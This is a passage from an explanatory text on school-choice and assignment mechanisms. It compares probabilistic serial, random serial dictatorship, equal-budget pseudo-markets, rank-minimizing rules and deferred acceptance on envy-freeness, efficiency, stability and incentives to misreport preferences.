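Hashimoto and colleagues found a way to recognise a PS table without running the algorithm. If a student has some chance of getting an item s, their chance of getting s or something they prefer to it must be no higher than any other student's chance of getting s or something that other student prefers to it. When there are no spare items and everyone accepts every item, PS is the only rule that always meets this condition. The RSD table above fails it because student 3 has some chance of getting b and a 5/6 chance of getting b or better, while student 1 has only a 2/3 chance of getting b or better.

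The algorithm needs adjusting if students may be indifferent between items. Sethuraman and Ye describe a student who prefers a to b and another who likes both equally. If both start on a, each gets half of it, although the second student could have eaten b and been just as happy. *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) extended PS to cover such cases.

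Envy-freeness can also leave students without an item. Suppose student 1 accepts only a, while student 2 prefers a but also accepts b. Giving a to student 1 and b to student 2 places both. An sd-envy-free table has to give them equal chances of a, so it places at most 1.5 students on average. *Size versus fairness in the assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2013) shows that, in the worst large cases, PS places only about 63.2% as many students as possible, and that no envy-free rule has a better guarantee.

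Envy-freeness also doesn't prevent people from getting their last choice. In 22 of the 24 Uruguayan cooperatives, PS would give at least one family some chance of the flat it liked least. Demeulemeester and Pereyra propose a rule that puts the worst-off families first. Their rule would do this in only three cooperatives, but fewer families would get their first choice.

### A lie that pays under probabilistic serial

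RSD is strategyproof and PS isn't. *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) uses the second example to show this. Suppose b, a and c are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to student 3. If student 3 is truthful, they get b with probability 3/4 and c otherwise, for an expected value of 0.75.

At first only student 3 would eat b, but the other two would finish a before student 3 turned to it. So student 3 reports a, b, c instead. All three students now eat a until time 1/3, and then students 1 and 3 share b until time 5/6. Student 3 gets a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which are worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. More generally, student 3 gains from the lie if a is worth more than 3/4 as much as b.

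The lie also makes the result inefficient. Student 1 now has a 1/2 chance of b but prefers a, and student 3 has a 1/3 chance of a but prefers b, so both would gain by trading some of these chances. PS is efficient and envy-free with respect to the submitted rankings, which may not be the students' true ones.

The lie is risky because it lowers student 3's chance of b from 3/4 to 1/2. When there are no more items than students, PS is weakly strategyproof: no lie produces a lottery that strictly dominates the truthful one. In *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) prove that finding the lie with the highest expected value is NP-hard, so finding it may be impractical in large markets even for someone who knows every other student's ranking. They also note that a cautious student who knows nothing about the others' rankings does best to tell the truth.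 But in their experiments, the share of cases where somebody could gain by lying rose to about 99% as the number of items per student grew.

The possible gain from lying also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many students as items, no lie can raise a student's expected value by more than 50%. Student 3's lie raises it by about 7%, and the average gains in their simulations were small. Garg and colleagues cite a result by Kojima and Manea that truth-telling becomes optimal for a student with given values once there are enough copies of each item.

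### Equal budgets of artificial money

PS uses only students' rankings, so it can't take into account how strongly they prefer one item to another. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) had already proposed a rule that does. Each student reports a value for every item and gets the same budget of artificial money. Each item has a price, and a 40% chance of getting it costs 40% of that price. A computer buys each student the affordable lottery with the highest expected value, choosing the cheapest if several are equally good. The prices must make total demand for each item equal its supply.

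In one of their examples, two people value items A, B and C at 100, 10 and 0, and a third values them at 100, 80 and 0. All three rank the items the same way, so RSD and PS give everyone a one-third chance of each item, with an expected value of 36⅔ for each of the first two and 60 for the third. If each person instead has a budget of 1 and the items are priced at 2, 1 and 0, the first two each buy a half chance of A and take a half chance of C, which is free, while the third buys B outright. The expected values rise to 50 for each of the first two and 80 for the third.

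Nobody envies anyone else, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought anyone else's lottery. The result is also efficient. If another assignment were better for somebody and worse for nobody, anyone who gained would have a lottery that costs more than their budget. Nobody else's lottery could be cheaper than before, because each person already has the cheapest of their best options. The total cost would therefore rise, which is impossible because the items and their prices haven't changed.

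This kind of envy-freeness depends on the reported values. The first person has no envy because B is worth only 10 to them, but the table isn't sd-envy-free, because they have a half chance of getting A or B while the third person is certain to get one of them. An sd-envy-free table with no spare items also gives everyone a lottery at least as good as an equal chance of every item, since that is the average of all the rows. The first person's lottery fails this test too, because an equal chance would give them A or B two-thirds of the time. Basteck's *Fair Solutions to the Random Assignment Problem* studies this conflict between the guarantees that PS and equal budgets offer.

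Students can also gain by misreporting their values, because their reports affect the prices. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe three people who value items A, B and C at 100, 90, 0; at 100, 60, 0; and at 100, 10, 0. If everyone is truthful, the second person gets an expected value of 53.3. By claiming that B is worth 77.46, they raise the price of B and lower the price of A. Their chance of B increases from 11% to 24%, while their chance of A falls only from 47% to 41%, and their expected value rises to 55.0. Each person's influence on prices shrinks as the market grows, and *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) proves that the incentive to lie vanishes.

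Finding the prices is a harder practical problem. Garg and colleagues report that computing them is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, and that the same is true of finding any assignment that is both envy-free and efficient for given values. They offer a fast method that is envy-free and nearly efficient, in that no other assignment could multiply everyone's expected value by more than about 1.44. For PS, they prove that this factor is at most ln n + 1 with n students, or about 5.6 with 100. A designer who prefers full efficiency can use a method by Tröbst and Vazirani, under which no student values another's lottery at more than twice their own.

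### Without expected utility

Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that people judge a lottery by its expected value. This implies that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery won't change their preference. Experiments have repeatedly found people who violate this assumption. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) shows that, under much weaker assumptions, suitable prices still always exist when budgets are equal. The resulting assignment is envy-free and at least weakly efficient, meaning that no other assignment is strictly better for everyone.

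An envy-free assignment cannot always be fully efficient. In one example with three people, every envy-free assignment could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. One of the three has intransitive preferences over the items themselves. For a broad class of preferences that includes expected utility, an efficient and envy-free assignment exists whenever everyone's preferences over the items are transitive.

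This is useful even if the designer collects only rankings. Suppose students compare two lotteries by imagining an independent draw from each, and prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the better item. PS is envy-free by this standard but often inefficient. Becker and colleagues cite simulations in which every student strictly preferred the same alternative to the PS assignment in more than a quarter of cases with four students, and in over 90% with seven. Equal budgets give an assignment that is both efficient and envy-free by this standard, though it is not known whether computing it is as hard as computing the version with reported values.

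In the second example, this rule gives students 1 and 2 each an even chance of a or c, and gives student 3 b for certain. Student 1's lottery and student 3's are equally likely to give the better item, so student 1 does not envy student 3 in this sense. A designer should be cautious about relying on this, because student 1 would envy student 3 under expected utility if b were worth more than half as much as a.

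### Envy before and after the draw

Everything so far concerns students' chances before the draw. After the draw, if there are no spare items, everyone who missed their first choice envies someone. Students 1 and 2 both want a most, so at least one of them will be envious under any rule. If every matching the draw could produce were envy-free, the table would also be sd-envy-free, but the reverse doesn't hold.

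A definition can instead limit how often one student envies another after the draw. *Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires each student to be at least as likely to prefer their own item to another student's as they are to have higher priority than that student. When everyone has an equal claim, each student must prefer their own item at least half the time. RSD meets this requirement because each student picks before any given rival in half of the orders.

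This standard can miss serious unfairness. Shen and colleagues describe two students with identical rankings of 100 items and equal priority. Half the time, the first student gets the best item and the second gets the worst. The other half of the time, the first gets the worst and the second gets the second-worst. Each student prefers their own item to the other's in half of the draws, yet the first student's lottery is far better.

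A rule with less envy before the draw can have more afterwards. In the second example, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Largest shortfall before the draw | Expected number of envious students after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic serial | 0 | 1.25 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 1/6 | 1.17 |
| Equal budgets, using rankings only | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column is the expected number of students who miss their first choice. PS has the highest number because it removes student 1's envy by giving student 1 some of student 3's chance of b, and b is only student 1's second choice.

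A designer who cares most about envy after the draw should therefore give out as many first choices as possible. *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation* (2021) describes a fast way to do this when there are no spare items, which is to link each student to their favourite item and find the largest matching among these links. With spare items, minimising envy becomes NP-hard, even if students only sort the items into good and bad.

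## Requiring rank efficiency: what it gains and why it invites lying

Giving out as many first choices as possible reduces envy after the draw. It also improves public figures that administrators care about. Featherstone (2011) points out in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency and a new (but familiar) class* that school districts in New York City and San Francisco announce how many students got one of their top choices and how many got no place. In 2011, Harvard Business School used random serial dictatorship (RSD) to assign first-year students to countries for projects abroad. Some students got an unpopular country that they had ranked last, and administrators wanted to swap them with students who minded that country less. They gave up the idea only because it would have broken the school's promise of strategyproofness.

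### Comparing rank distributions

Let N(k) be the expected number of students who get one of their k favourite schools under table P, which is the sum of Pᵢ(k) over all students. P is rank efficient if no other feasible table has totals N′ with

N′(k) ≥ N(k) for every k, with > for at least one k.

Rank efficiency implies ordinal efficiency. If another table gave some students better lotteries and nobody a worse one, its rank distribution would also be better, because that distribution is the sum of all students' cumulative chances.

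A Pareto efficient matching need not be rank efficient. Featherstone describes five students and five schools with one seat each. Student 1 ranks V first and Z second. The other four rank V then W, W then X, X then Y, and Y then Z. If student 1 gets V, the other four get their second choices. If student 1 gets Z, the other four get their first choices. Both matchings are Pareto efficient, the first because student 1 would lose by moving from V to Z, but only the second is rank efficient.

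In the running example, Ana and Ben rank the schools A, B, C and Cleo ranks them A, C, B. Under RSD, the expected numbers of students who get their first choice, one of their top two and one of their top three are 1, 8/3 and 3. A matching that sends Cleo to C raises the second number to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, so the RSD table is not rank efficient, although it is ordinally efficient here.

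Rank efficiency therefore counts one student's second choice as much as another's, a judgement that Pareto efficiency avoids. Featherstone defends this as the judgement somebody would make without knowing which student they will turn out to be. The defence works if the designer has no reason to think that some students lose more than others by missing their first choice. It is weaker if, say, one student's second choice is around the corner and another's is an hour away by bus.

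### Average rank and the number of first choices

The rank-minimizing rule (RM) picks a matching with the lowest average rank. With n students and m schools, the sum of the ranks is

n + [n − N(1)] + [n − N(2)] + … + [n − N(m−1)],

because each student adds 1, plus another 1 for every k at which they don't yet have one of their top k schools. A better rank distribution always lowers this sum, so every matching that RM can pick is rank efficient.

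Other matchings can be rank efficient too. Suppose students 1 and 2 rank four schools A, B, C, D, student 3 ranks them B, D, A, C, and student 4 ranks them C, A, B, D. Compare these two matchings:

| Schools of students 1 to 4 | Ranks | N(1), N(2), N(3), N(4) | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, B, C | 1, 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 7 |
| A, B, D, C | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 4, 4 | 6 |

Both matchings are rank efficient, and neither has a better rank distribution than the other. RM could pick the matching with a rank sum of 6. The other is rank-maximal, meaning it gives as many students as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second choice given that number of first choices, and so on. A district that advertises its first-choice rate might prefer the rank-maximal matching, although it leaves student 2 with their last choice.

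The term "rank-efficient" can cause confusion. Ortega and Klein (2022), in *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, apply it only to matchings that minimise the average rank, which would exclude the rank-maximal matching in this example.

### Computing a rank-efficient assignment

A linear program can find rank-efficient assignments. The designer chooses values v₁ > v₂ > … > vₘ for a first choice, a second choice and so on, and the computer finds the probabilities P(i, s) that maximise

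the sum of v(rankᵢ(s)) × P(i, s) over all students i and schools s,

where v(k) means vₖ. Each student's probabilities must sum to 1, each school's must sum to no more than its seats, and none can be negative. Featherstone proves that a table is rank efficient exactly when it solves this program for some choice of values. One direction follows from rewriting the total as

n·vₘ + (v₁ − v₂)·N(1) + (v₂ − v₃)·N(2) + … + (vₘ₋₁ − vₘ)·N(m−1).

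Every bracket is positive, so a better rank distribution would give a higher total. The other direction needs a separating-hyperplane theorem from geometry.

Equally spaced values give RM. If each value is n + 1 times the next one, the result is rank-maximal, because the total is then like a number in base n + 1 whose digits are the numbers of first choices, second choices and so on. The largest total therefore has the most first choices.

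The values can also have a practical meaning. Teach for America, which places graduates as teachers in struggling American schools, tells successful applicants where they would work when it offers them a job. It wants as many as possible to accept, so vₖ could be the probability that an applicant accepts their kth choice. Before 2011, staff spent about a week looking for swaps in a computer's initial match, most of which made some applicants worse off to help others. Featherstone and Alvin Roth imitated this process with a linear program that took 30 seconds, and the organisation adopted it.

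In the running example, the choice of values makes no difference. The matchings with Cleo at C have a total of v₁ + 2v₂, those with Cleo at A have v₁ + v₂ + v₃, and those with Cleo at B have v₁ + 2v₃. The first total is always the highest, so every rank-efficient rule sends Cleo to C for certain. Tossing a coin between Ana and Ben for A gives this table:

| | A | B | C | Expected rank | Expected rank under RSD |
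|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 11/6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 11/6 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 |

The average rank falls from 16/9 to 5/3, but Cleo does worse than under RSD. She ranks A first, as Ana and Ben do, but has no chance of getting it because she ranks C second and they rank it last. Denying her A can conflict with envy-freeness, and with stability if she has priority at A.

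An auditor can confirm that a matching has the lowest possible rank sum without checking every other matching. Suppose we add 1 to each student's rank for A. Ana's and Ben's lowest adjusted rank is then 2, for either A (1 + 1) or B. Cleo's is also 2, for either A or C. The adjusted ranks in any matching therefore sum to at least 6. Exactly one student gets A, so the original ranks sum to at least 5. Software for linear programs reports such adjustments, known as dual prices, along with its solution.

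### How much better the ranks get

Featherstone reports a comparison based on 900 Harvard Business School students' rankings of 11 countries. The school had used a strategyproof rule, so there is some reason to think the rankings were truthful. Probabilistic serial produced almost the same rank distribution as RSD. A linear program with values falling from 100 for a first choice to 0.5 for a last choice raised the number of students who got their first or second choice by more than 15%, or about 120 people.

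The gap can be much larger with long lists. Suppose there are n students and n schools with one seat each, and every ranking is random. Under RSD, when r schools are left, the next student's best remaining school is on average number (n + 1)/(r + 1) on their list. Averaging over r from 1 to n gives about 4.2 for 100 students and 5.8 for 500, and the average grows roughly like ln n. The last student gets the only school left, which is on average halfway down their list.

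Under RM, the average rank stays bounded however large the market gets. Ortega and Klein take this from a 2004 result by Robert Parviainen, which puts the limit between 1.64 and 2. They note that Nikzad independently proved a bound of 7.75, which Sethuraman then lowered to 2. RM keeps the average rank low because it can make room for a student through a chain of small moves by others, whereas a student who chooses late under RSD has to take what is left.

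*Improving Efficiency and Equality in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022), a working-paper version of the same study, compared RM with deferred acceptance (DA) and top trading cycles (TTC) in 1,000 simulations of such markets. Under TTC, each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. Students in a closed loop get the schools they point to.

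| | RM | TTC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, 100 students | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rank of the worst-placed student, 100 students | 6 | 64 | 23 |
| Average rank, 500 students | 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Rank of the worst-placed student, 500 students | 8 | 315 | 43 |

RSD has the same rank distribution as TTC in large markets of this kind, so the TTC column also describes RSD.

Random rankings are favourable to RM, because they spread demand evenly over the schools. At the other extreme, if everyone submits the same list, every matching that fills the same seats has the same rank distribution, and RM can't improve on anything. Real preferences lie somewhere in between, so Ortega and Klein also used data on 10,131 students and 244 schools from Budapest's 2015 secondary school admissions. Students there list only 4.1 schools on average. The study therefore compared the rules twice, once with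 the submitted lists and once with complete rankings estimated from them:

| | RM | TTC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Submitted lists** | | | |
| Average rank of placed students | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Rank of the worst-placed student | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Students with justified envy | 46% | 44% | 0 |
| Students without a place | 2,555 | 2,508 | 2,704 |
| **Estimated full rankings** | | | |
| Average rank | 2.7 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
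| Rank of the worst-placed student | 16 | 244 | 241 |
| Students with justified envy | 58% | 64% | 0 |

With full rankings, RM sends less than 2% of students to their tenth choice or worse, compared with 16% under TTC and 41% under DA. These large gains depend on estimates of how students would rank more than 200 schools they didn't list. With the lists families actually submitted, the average student gains about half a place.

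RM can create justified envy because it ignores priorities. It still does about as well on this measure as TTC, which uses them, because students under RM have fewer schools they prefer to their own. With random priorities, a student has a 50% chance of outranking whoever holds any given seat. A student with their second choice therefore has justified envy half the time, and one with their third choice three-quarters of the time. Ortega and Klein assume that RM gives half of the students their first choice, a quarter their second, an eighth their third and so on. On that assumption, one-third of students under RM have justified envy in large random markets, compared with 39% under TTC. Their simulations suggest that RM does slightly better than they assume, with about 53% of students getting their first choice.

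### Why no rank-efficient rule is strategyproof

With two students and two schools, RSD is both rank efficient and strategyproof. With three of each, no rule is both.

Suppose a rank-efficient rule receives the list A, B, C from all three students. Somebody must get A, so at least one student, say Cleo, has a positive chance of it. Suppose her true ranking is A, C, B. If she had reported it, the lists would have been those of the running example, where every rank-efficient rule assigns her to C for certain. She therefore has a chance of getting her first choice only if she lies, so the rule is not strategyproof.

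The proof doesn't assume that the rule is fair or uses particular values. To extend it to larger markets, we can add any number of students, each with a different extra school as their favourite, and have the original three students rank the extra schools last. A rank-efficient rule gives the added students their favourites, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

This lie is a gamble. If the rule treats identical lists identically, Cleo exchanges a certain C for an equal chance of A, B or C. Measured from her last choice, this pays only if C is worth less than half as much to her as A. Featherstone's own proof uses four students and a lie without any risk:

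| Student | True ranking | School if all are truthful | School if student 1 reports W, X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, Z, … | Z | W |
| 2 | W, X, Z, … | W | Z |
| 3 | X, Y, Z, … | X | X |
| 4 | Y, W, … | Y | Y |

Students 3 and 4 take their first choices, so either student 1 or student 2 must take Z. If everyone reports truthfully, student 1 gets Z, because student 1 ranks it second and student 2 ranks it third. If student 1 instead ranks Z last, giving Z to student 2 produces a better rank distribution, and student 1 gets W for certain. Rank-efficient rules are therefore not even weakly strategyproof, whereas probabilistic serial is when there are no more items than students.

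Mennle and Seuken reach the same conclusion with an example of only three students. Students 1 and 2 rank the schools A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them C, A, B. A rank-efficient rule gives C to student 3, so at least one of the other two has some chance of getting B. That student would be certain to get A by reporting A, C, B instead.

In all three examples, the student lowers the ranking of the school they would get if they reported truthfully. A rank-efficient rule gives a contested place to whoever would drop furthest down their list without it, so it rewards students for exaggerating how little they like their fallback.

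Mennle and Seuken use their example to show that rank-efficient rules lack a property called upper invariance. A rule has this property if swapping two neighbouring schools on a student's list never changes the student's chance of getting a school ranked above both. In the example, swapping B and C changes the chance of A. As a result, a designer can't make the problem negligible by using RM only occasionally. Suppose a rule runs RM a tenth of the time, breaking ties evenly, and RSD otherwise. Students 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of A or B. The lie changes student 1's chances of A, B and C to 55%, 30% and 15%. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the lie benefits student 1 whenever B is worth less than 1/4. Using RM less often lowers this threshold, but never to zero, so a student who cares about little except their first choice still has a reason to lie.

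### How much lying to expect

In these examples, the liar has a good idea of what the others will report. Featherstone also considers the opposite case, in which a student must rank every school and has no idea which ones are popular. Such a student does best to be truthful. If swapping two schools on the list helps for some set of reports by the others, it hurts when those two schools trade places in all of those reports, and the student considers both cases equally likely. Teach for America made a similar argument when it chose its linear program. Its applicants apply once, live far apart and know little about which regions are popular.

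Families in one city know more than that. Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, notes that parent groups often keep track of past lists and results. He asks whether a lie would look attractive to somebody who knows which outcomes each list can lead to, but can't work out when each one occurs. A lie is "obvious" in this sense if its best possible outcome is better than that of the truth, or if its worst possible outcome is better. Troyan proves that RM never allows an obvious lie:

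- The best outcome of the truth is the student's first choice, which no lie can improve on.
- Let k be the smallest number such that the student's top k schools have enough seats for everyone. A truthful student never gets anything worse than their kth choice, because one of their top k schools would then have an empty seat.
- Suppose the student lies and everyone else happens to submit the same false list. The student could then end up at any of the schools needed to seat everyone. These can't all be among the student's true top k − 1 schools, which have too few seats. So the worst outcome of the lie is at least as bad as the kth choice.

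This is a weak guarantee. If there are as many students as schools and each school has one seat, any list a student submits could get them their last choice, so no lie can improve the worst case. The result also has little bearing on parents who know roughly which schools are popular, which is enough to lie usefully.

*Strategic Manipulation of Preferences in the Rank Minimization Mechanism* (Tasnim, Weesie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a student to manipulate RM. The student ranks their top one, two or three schools truthfully and fills the rest of the list with schools that have more first-choice applicants than seats, the most popular first. RM is unlikely to assign the student to those schools, because other students rank them higher. The list also omits the less popular schools where RM might have placed the student, so the student is more likely to get one of their true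 favourites.

The researchers tested this lie on three kinds of artificial market, with 2,000 people and 10 items, and on the preferences of 7,500 students in Amsterdam. RM still gave a better average rank than RSD in most cases, and did worse only when about half of the students or more used the lie to get their first choice, or one of their top two. Competition for popular schools increased RM's advantage over RSD but also made the lying more harmful. The comparison assumes that everybody is truthful under RSD, which favors RSD, since Freer and colleagues found that most parents misreported even under a strategyproof rule.

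Ortega and Klein found much smaller effects in Budapest. They let between 20% and 80% of the students who had an incentive to lie move either their first choice or their assigned school to the bottom of their list. The average rank rose from 1.48 to at most 1.56, and the worst-placed student still got a sixth or seventh choice. These lies are cruder than the one in the Amsterdam study because they don't use information about popularity, so the results are probably close to a best case.

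Even if lying doesn't worsen the average rank much, it changes who benefits. In simulations by Tasnim and colleagues, students who lied always had a better average rank than those who told the truth. Lying can backfire, especially for someone who aims only for their first choice, but a district that adopts RM should expect well-informed families to do better at the expense of honest ones. We discuss how people behave under RM in laboratory experiments when we compare compromise rules.

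### When students can refuse a place

The possibility of ending up at a bad school deters some lies. If students can turn down their place, for example because they have a private school to fall back on, this deterrent disappears.

*Strategic Analysis of Fair Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms with Agent Refusal Option* (Okumura, 2024) gives an example with three students and two schools, X and Y, with one seat each. Student 1 ranks X first, no place second and Y third. Students 2 and 3 both rank X first, Y second and no place third. If everyone is truthful, RM always leaves student 1 without a place, because that is student 1's second choice but the other students' third.

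Student 1 can instead claim that having no place is the worst outcome. All three lists are then identical, and a rule that breaks ties evenly gives each student an equal chance of X, Y or nothing. Student 1 now has a one-third chance of X and can refuse Y. But then Y stays empty a third of the time, even though another student wants it and has no place.

Okumura proves that this lie never hurts a student when RM chooses among the best matchings with equal probability and students can refuse. The lie can help if seats are scarce enough. If students can't refuse, any lie that makes a difference under RM with the same tie-breaking can leave the student worse off for some reports by the others.

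Short lists are risky if an unplaced student's score depends on the length of their list, as in the example with X and Y. Ortega and Klein scored unplaced students in Budapest one rank below their last listed school, so RM could keep the rank sum low by leaving students with short lists unplaced. Featherstone shows that always scoring an unplaced student as the worst possible rank, however short their list is, gives students a reason to submit short lists. If a student lists only popular schools, the program must either give them one of these or incur the largest penalty.

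Okumura also constructs a modified rule under which pretending to accept more schools sometimes harms the student who does it. Students may then gain by pretending to accept fewer, and Okumura proves that any fair rank-minimizing rule that removes the first problem has the second. Penalties for refusing a place would help, but they would also punish families who refuse for unavoidable reasons. The problem is mildest where few students have an alternative they prefer to some of the places on offer.

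## Testing stability against strategyproofness and efficiency

Rank-efficient rules give students reasons to misreport their preferences. Stable rules can also reward misreporting. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no stable rule is strategyproof for everyone in a market where both sides have preferences. He reports that incentives to misreport led the programme that matches American medical graduates with hospitals to replace its procedure in the early 1950s.

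### Why no stable rule is strategyproof for both sides

Two workers and two firms with one job each are enough to prove this, if anyone may refuse a partner:

| Worker | Worker's ranking | Firm | Firm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y | X | 2, 1 |
| 2 | Y, X | Y | 1, 2 |

There are two stable matchings. Sending worker 1 to X and worker 2 to Y gives both workers their first choice and both firms their second. Sending worker 1 to Y and worker 2 to X gives both firms their first choice and both workers their second.

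Suppose the rule favours the workers, so that X gets worker 1. X can claim that it would rather leave the job empty than hire worker 1. A stable rule then can't match worker 1 with X, and it can't leave worker 1 without a job, because Y ranks worker 1 first and worker 1 would accept Y. The only stable matching gives worker 1 to Y and worker 2 to X, so X gets its first choice by shortening its list. If the rule favours the firms instead, worker 1 can gain in the same way by claiming to accept only X.

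Tossing a coin between the two stable matchings doesn't help. A truthful X would then get worker 2 only some of the time, but it could guarantee getting worker 2 by shortening its list.

The proof depends on the right to refuse. If everyone has to accept any partner, Sugano shows that a market of this size has a rule that is stable and strategyproof for both sides. It matches any worker and firm who rank each other first, and if there is no such pair it lets worker 1 choose. This no longer works with three workers and three firms, which is the size of market that Roth used. The following example shows how a firm can gain there without refusing anyone:

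| Worker | Worker's ranking | Firm | Firm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z | X | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | X, Y, Z | Y | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | X, Y, Z | Z | 1, 2, 3 |

Under deferred acceptance (DA) with workers applying, X receives applications from workers 2 and 3. If X reports truthfully, it keeps worker 3, its second choice, and worker 1 ends up at Y and worker 2 at Z. If X instead reports the ranking 1, 2, 3, it keeps worker 2, its last choice, and rejects worker 3. Worker 3 then applies to Y and displaces worker 1, who applies to X and displaces worker 2, so X gets its first choice.

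If the rule favoured the firms, worker 1 would get X, and could get Y by reporting Y, Z, X.

Stability causes the conflict. Roth points out that a rule can be efficient and strategyproof for everyone if it lets the workers choose in a fixed order and ignores the firms' preferences. Workers do best by choosing truthfully, and firms can't gain by lying because the rule doesn't use their reports.

### What deferred acceptance still guarantees

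DA is strategyproof for workers when they apply to firms. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved this in 1981, and Roth proved it independently. A short proof uses the fact that the same workers are without a job in every stable matching, which is a companion to the Rural Hospital Theorem.

Suppose worker i could get firm s by lying, but would get something worse by telling the truth. Consider three lists that i might submit:

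- If i submits the true list, s and every firm that i prefers to s must reject i.
- If i submits the true list but cuts it off after s, the same firms reject i, who ends up without a job. The resulting matching is stable. It would still be stable if i had listed only s, because a shorter list can't create new blocking pairs.
- If i submits the lie, i gets s. This matching would also be stable if i had listed only s, because i then has the only firm on the list.

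So if i lists only s, i has a job in one stable matching and none in another. That is impossible, so the lie can't have helped.

DA is also the only stable rule that is strategyproof for students. *Coalitional Manipulability in School Choice* (Moreno-García and Torres-Martínez, 2026) credits this result to Alcalde and Barberà.

The guarantee of strategyproofness for the applying side assumes that each participant wants only one partner. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) shows that no stable rule is strategyproof for colleges that admit several students, even if the colleges make the offers. When colleges or firms fill many places, a stable rule can be strategyproof only for the individual students or workers.

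Roth gives another reason to protect individuals. Institutions often rank people by grades or exam scores, and anti-discrimination law already assumes that a court can examine a college's reasons, so an institution's misreporting is harder to hide. When workers apply under DA, a firm also never has a reason to misstate its first choice, although Roth shows that no stable rule can guarantee this for lower choices.

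Institutions can also lie about how many places they have. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, describe how New York City high schools did this before the city adopted DA. A school with 100 places might declare 40 and fill the other 60 privately. Under DA, many popular schools declared more places. Townsend Harris, for example, admitted 216 students in the first year and 346 three years later. Stability may have contributed to this, because it leaves schools with less to gain from private deals. However, no stable rule completely removes the incentive to hide places.

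### When large markets reduce the problem

Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak showed that schools' gains from misreporting their preferences or capacity become small as a market grows, if students' lists stay short. In the example with X, Y and Z, the lie worked because rejecting one worker started a chain of applications that brought X a better worker. In a large market with short lists, many places stay empty, so such a chain is likely to end at an empty place or with someone who has no more firms to apply to. With long lists and few spare places, the chain is more likely to return to the firm that started it.

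Ravindranath and colleagues note that results of this kind usually need further assumptions about preferences, so size alone is not a reason to expect firms to be honest.

Short lists can create a strategic problem for students if the district imposes them. New York let students list only 12 schools, so a student who wanted to list more had to decide which to leave out. Between 72% and 80% of applicants listed fewer than 12, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues show that those who listed 12 had no reason to rank those schools in a false order.

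### The least instability a strategyproof rule must accept

A designer can also require strategyproofness for both sides and ask how much instability is then unavoidable. Sugano answers this question for three workers and three firms, assuming that everyone accepts every partner. Each of the six participants has six possible rankings, so there are 46,656 possible sets of reports. The rule must specify nine probabilities for each set, or 419,904 in all. Strategyproofness puts linear constraints on these probabilities, so a linear program can find the rule with the least instability.

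Instability here is the total shortfall in the test for stable lotteries described earlier. If the rule picks a single matching, this total equals the number of blocking pairs. The average gives equal weight to every set of reports.

| Rule, strategyproof for both sides | Average instability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers choose in a fixed order | 0.67 | 3 |
| Best worst case without a lottery | 0.42 | 2 |
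| Random serial dictatorship | 0.62–0.65 | 1.33 |
| Lottery with the lowest average | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Lottery with the lowest worst case | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The best lotteries remove almost two-thirds of the average instability of random serial dictatorship. The lotteries in the table never leave a worker and a firm both without a partner. Dropping this requirement lowers the best average instability only from 0.235 to 0.229. The worst case can't be lower in markets where participants may refuse partners, since a rule for such a market must also handle all the reports considered here.

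The rule without a lottery gives worker 1 their first choice. It then matches any remaining worker and firm who prefer each other to the alternative, and if there is no such pair, it lets worker 2 choose. This favours worker 1 only because of their number. Sugano found that any rule without a lottery must show some favouritism of this kind, unless it sometimes leaves both a worker and a firm unmatched.

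These numbers are weak evidence about larger markets. With four workers and four firms, the rule would have to specify about 1.8 trillion probabilities before any simplification. Sugano extends the rule without a lottery by letting participants choose in a fixed order until two workers and two firms are left. With up to ten on each side, this produces on average only about 0.25 fewer blocking pairs than letting everyone choose in order.

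### A stable matching that students would want to change

Where both sides have preferences, every stable matching is Pareto efficient for the market as a whole. If some change helped somebody and hurt nobody, a worker and firm newly matched by it would both be better off, so they would have been a blocking pair. In school choice, only the students' interests count, and a stable matching can then be wasteful. Here is an example with one seat at each school:

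| Student | Student's ranking | School | School's priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | a, b, c | b | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | a, b, c | c | any |

DA takes five rounds:

1. Student 1 applies to b. Students 2 and 3 apply to a, which keeps student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to b, which drops student 1.
3. Student 1 applies to a, which drops student 3.
4. Student 3 applies to b, which keeps student 2.
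5. Student 3 applies to c.

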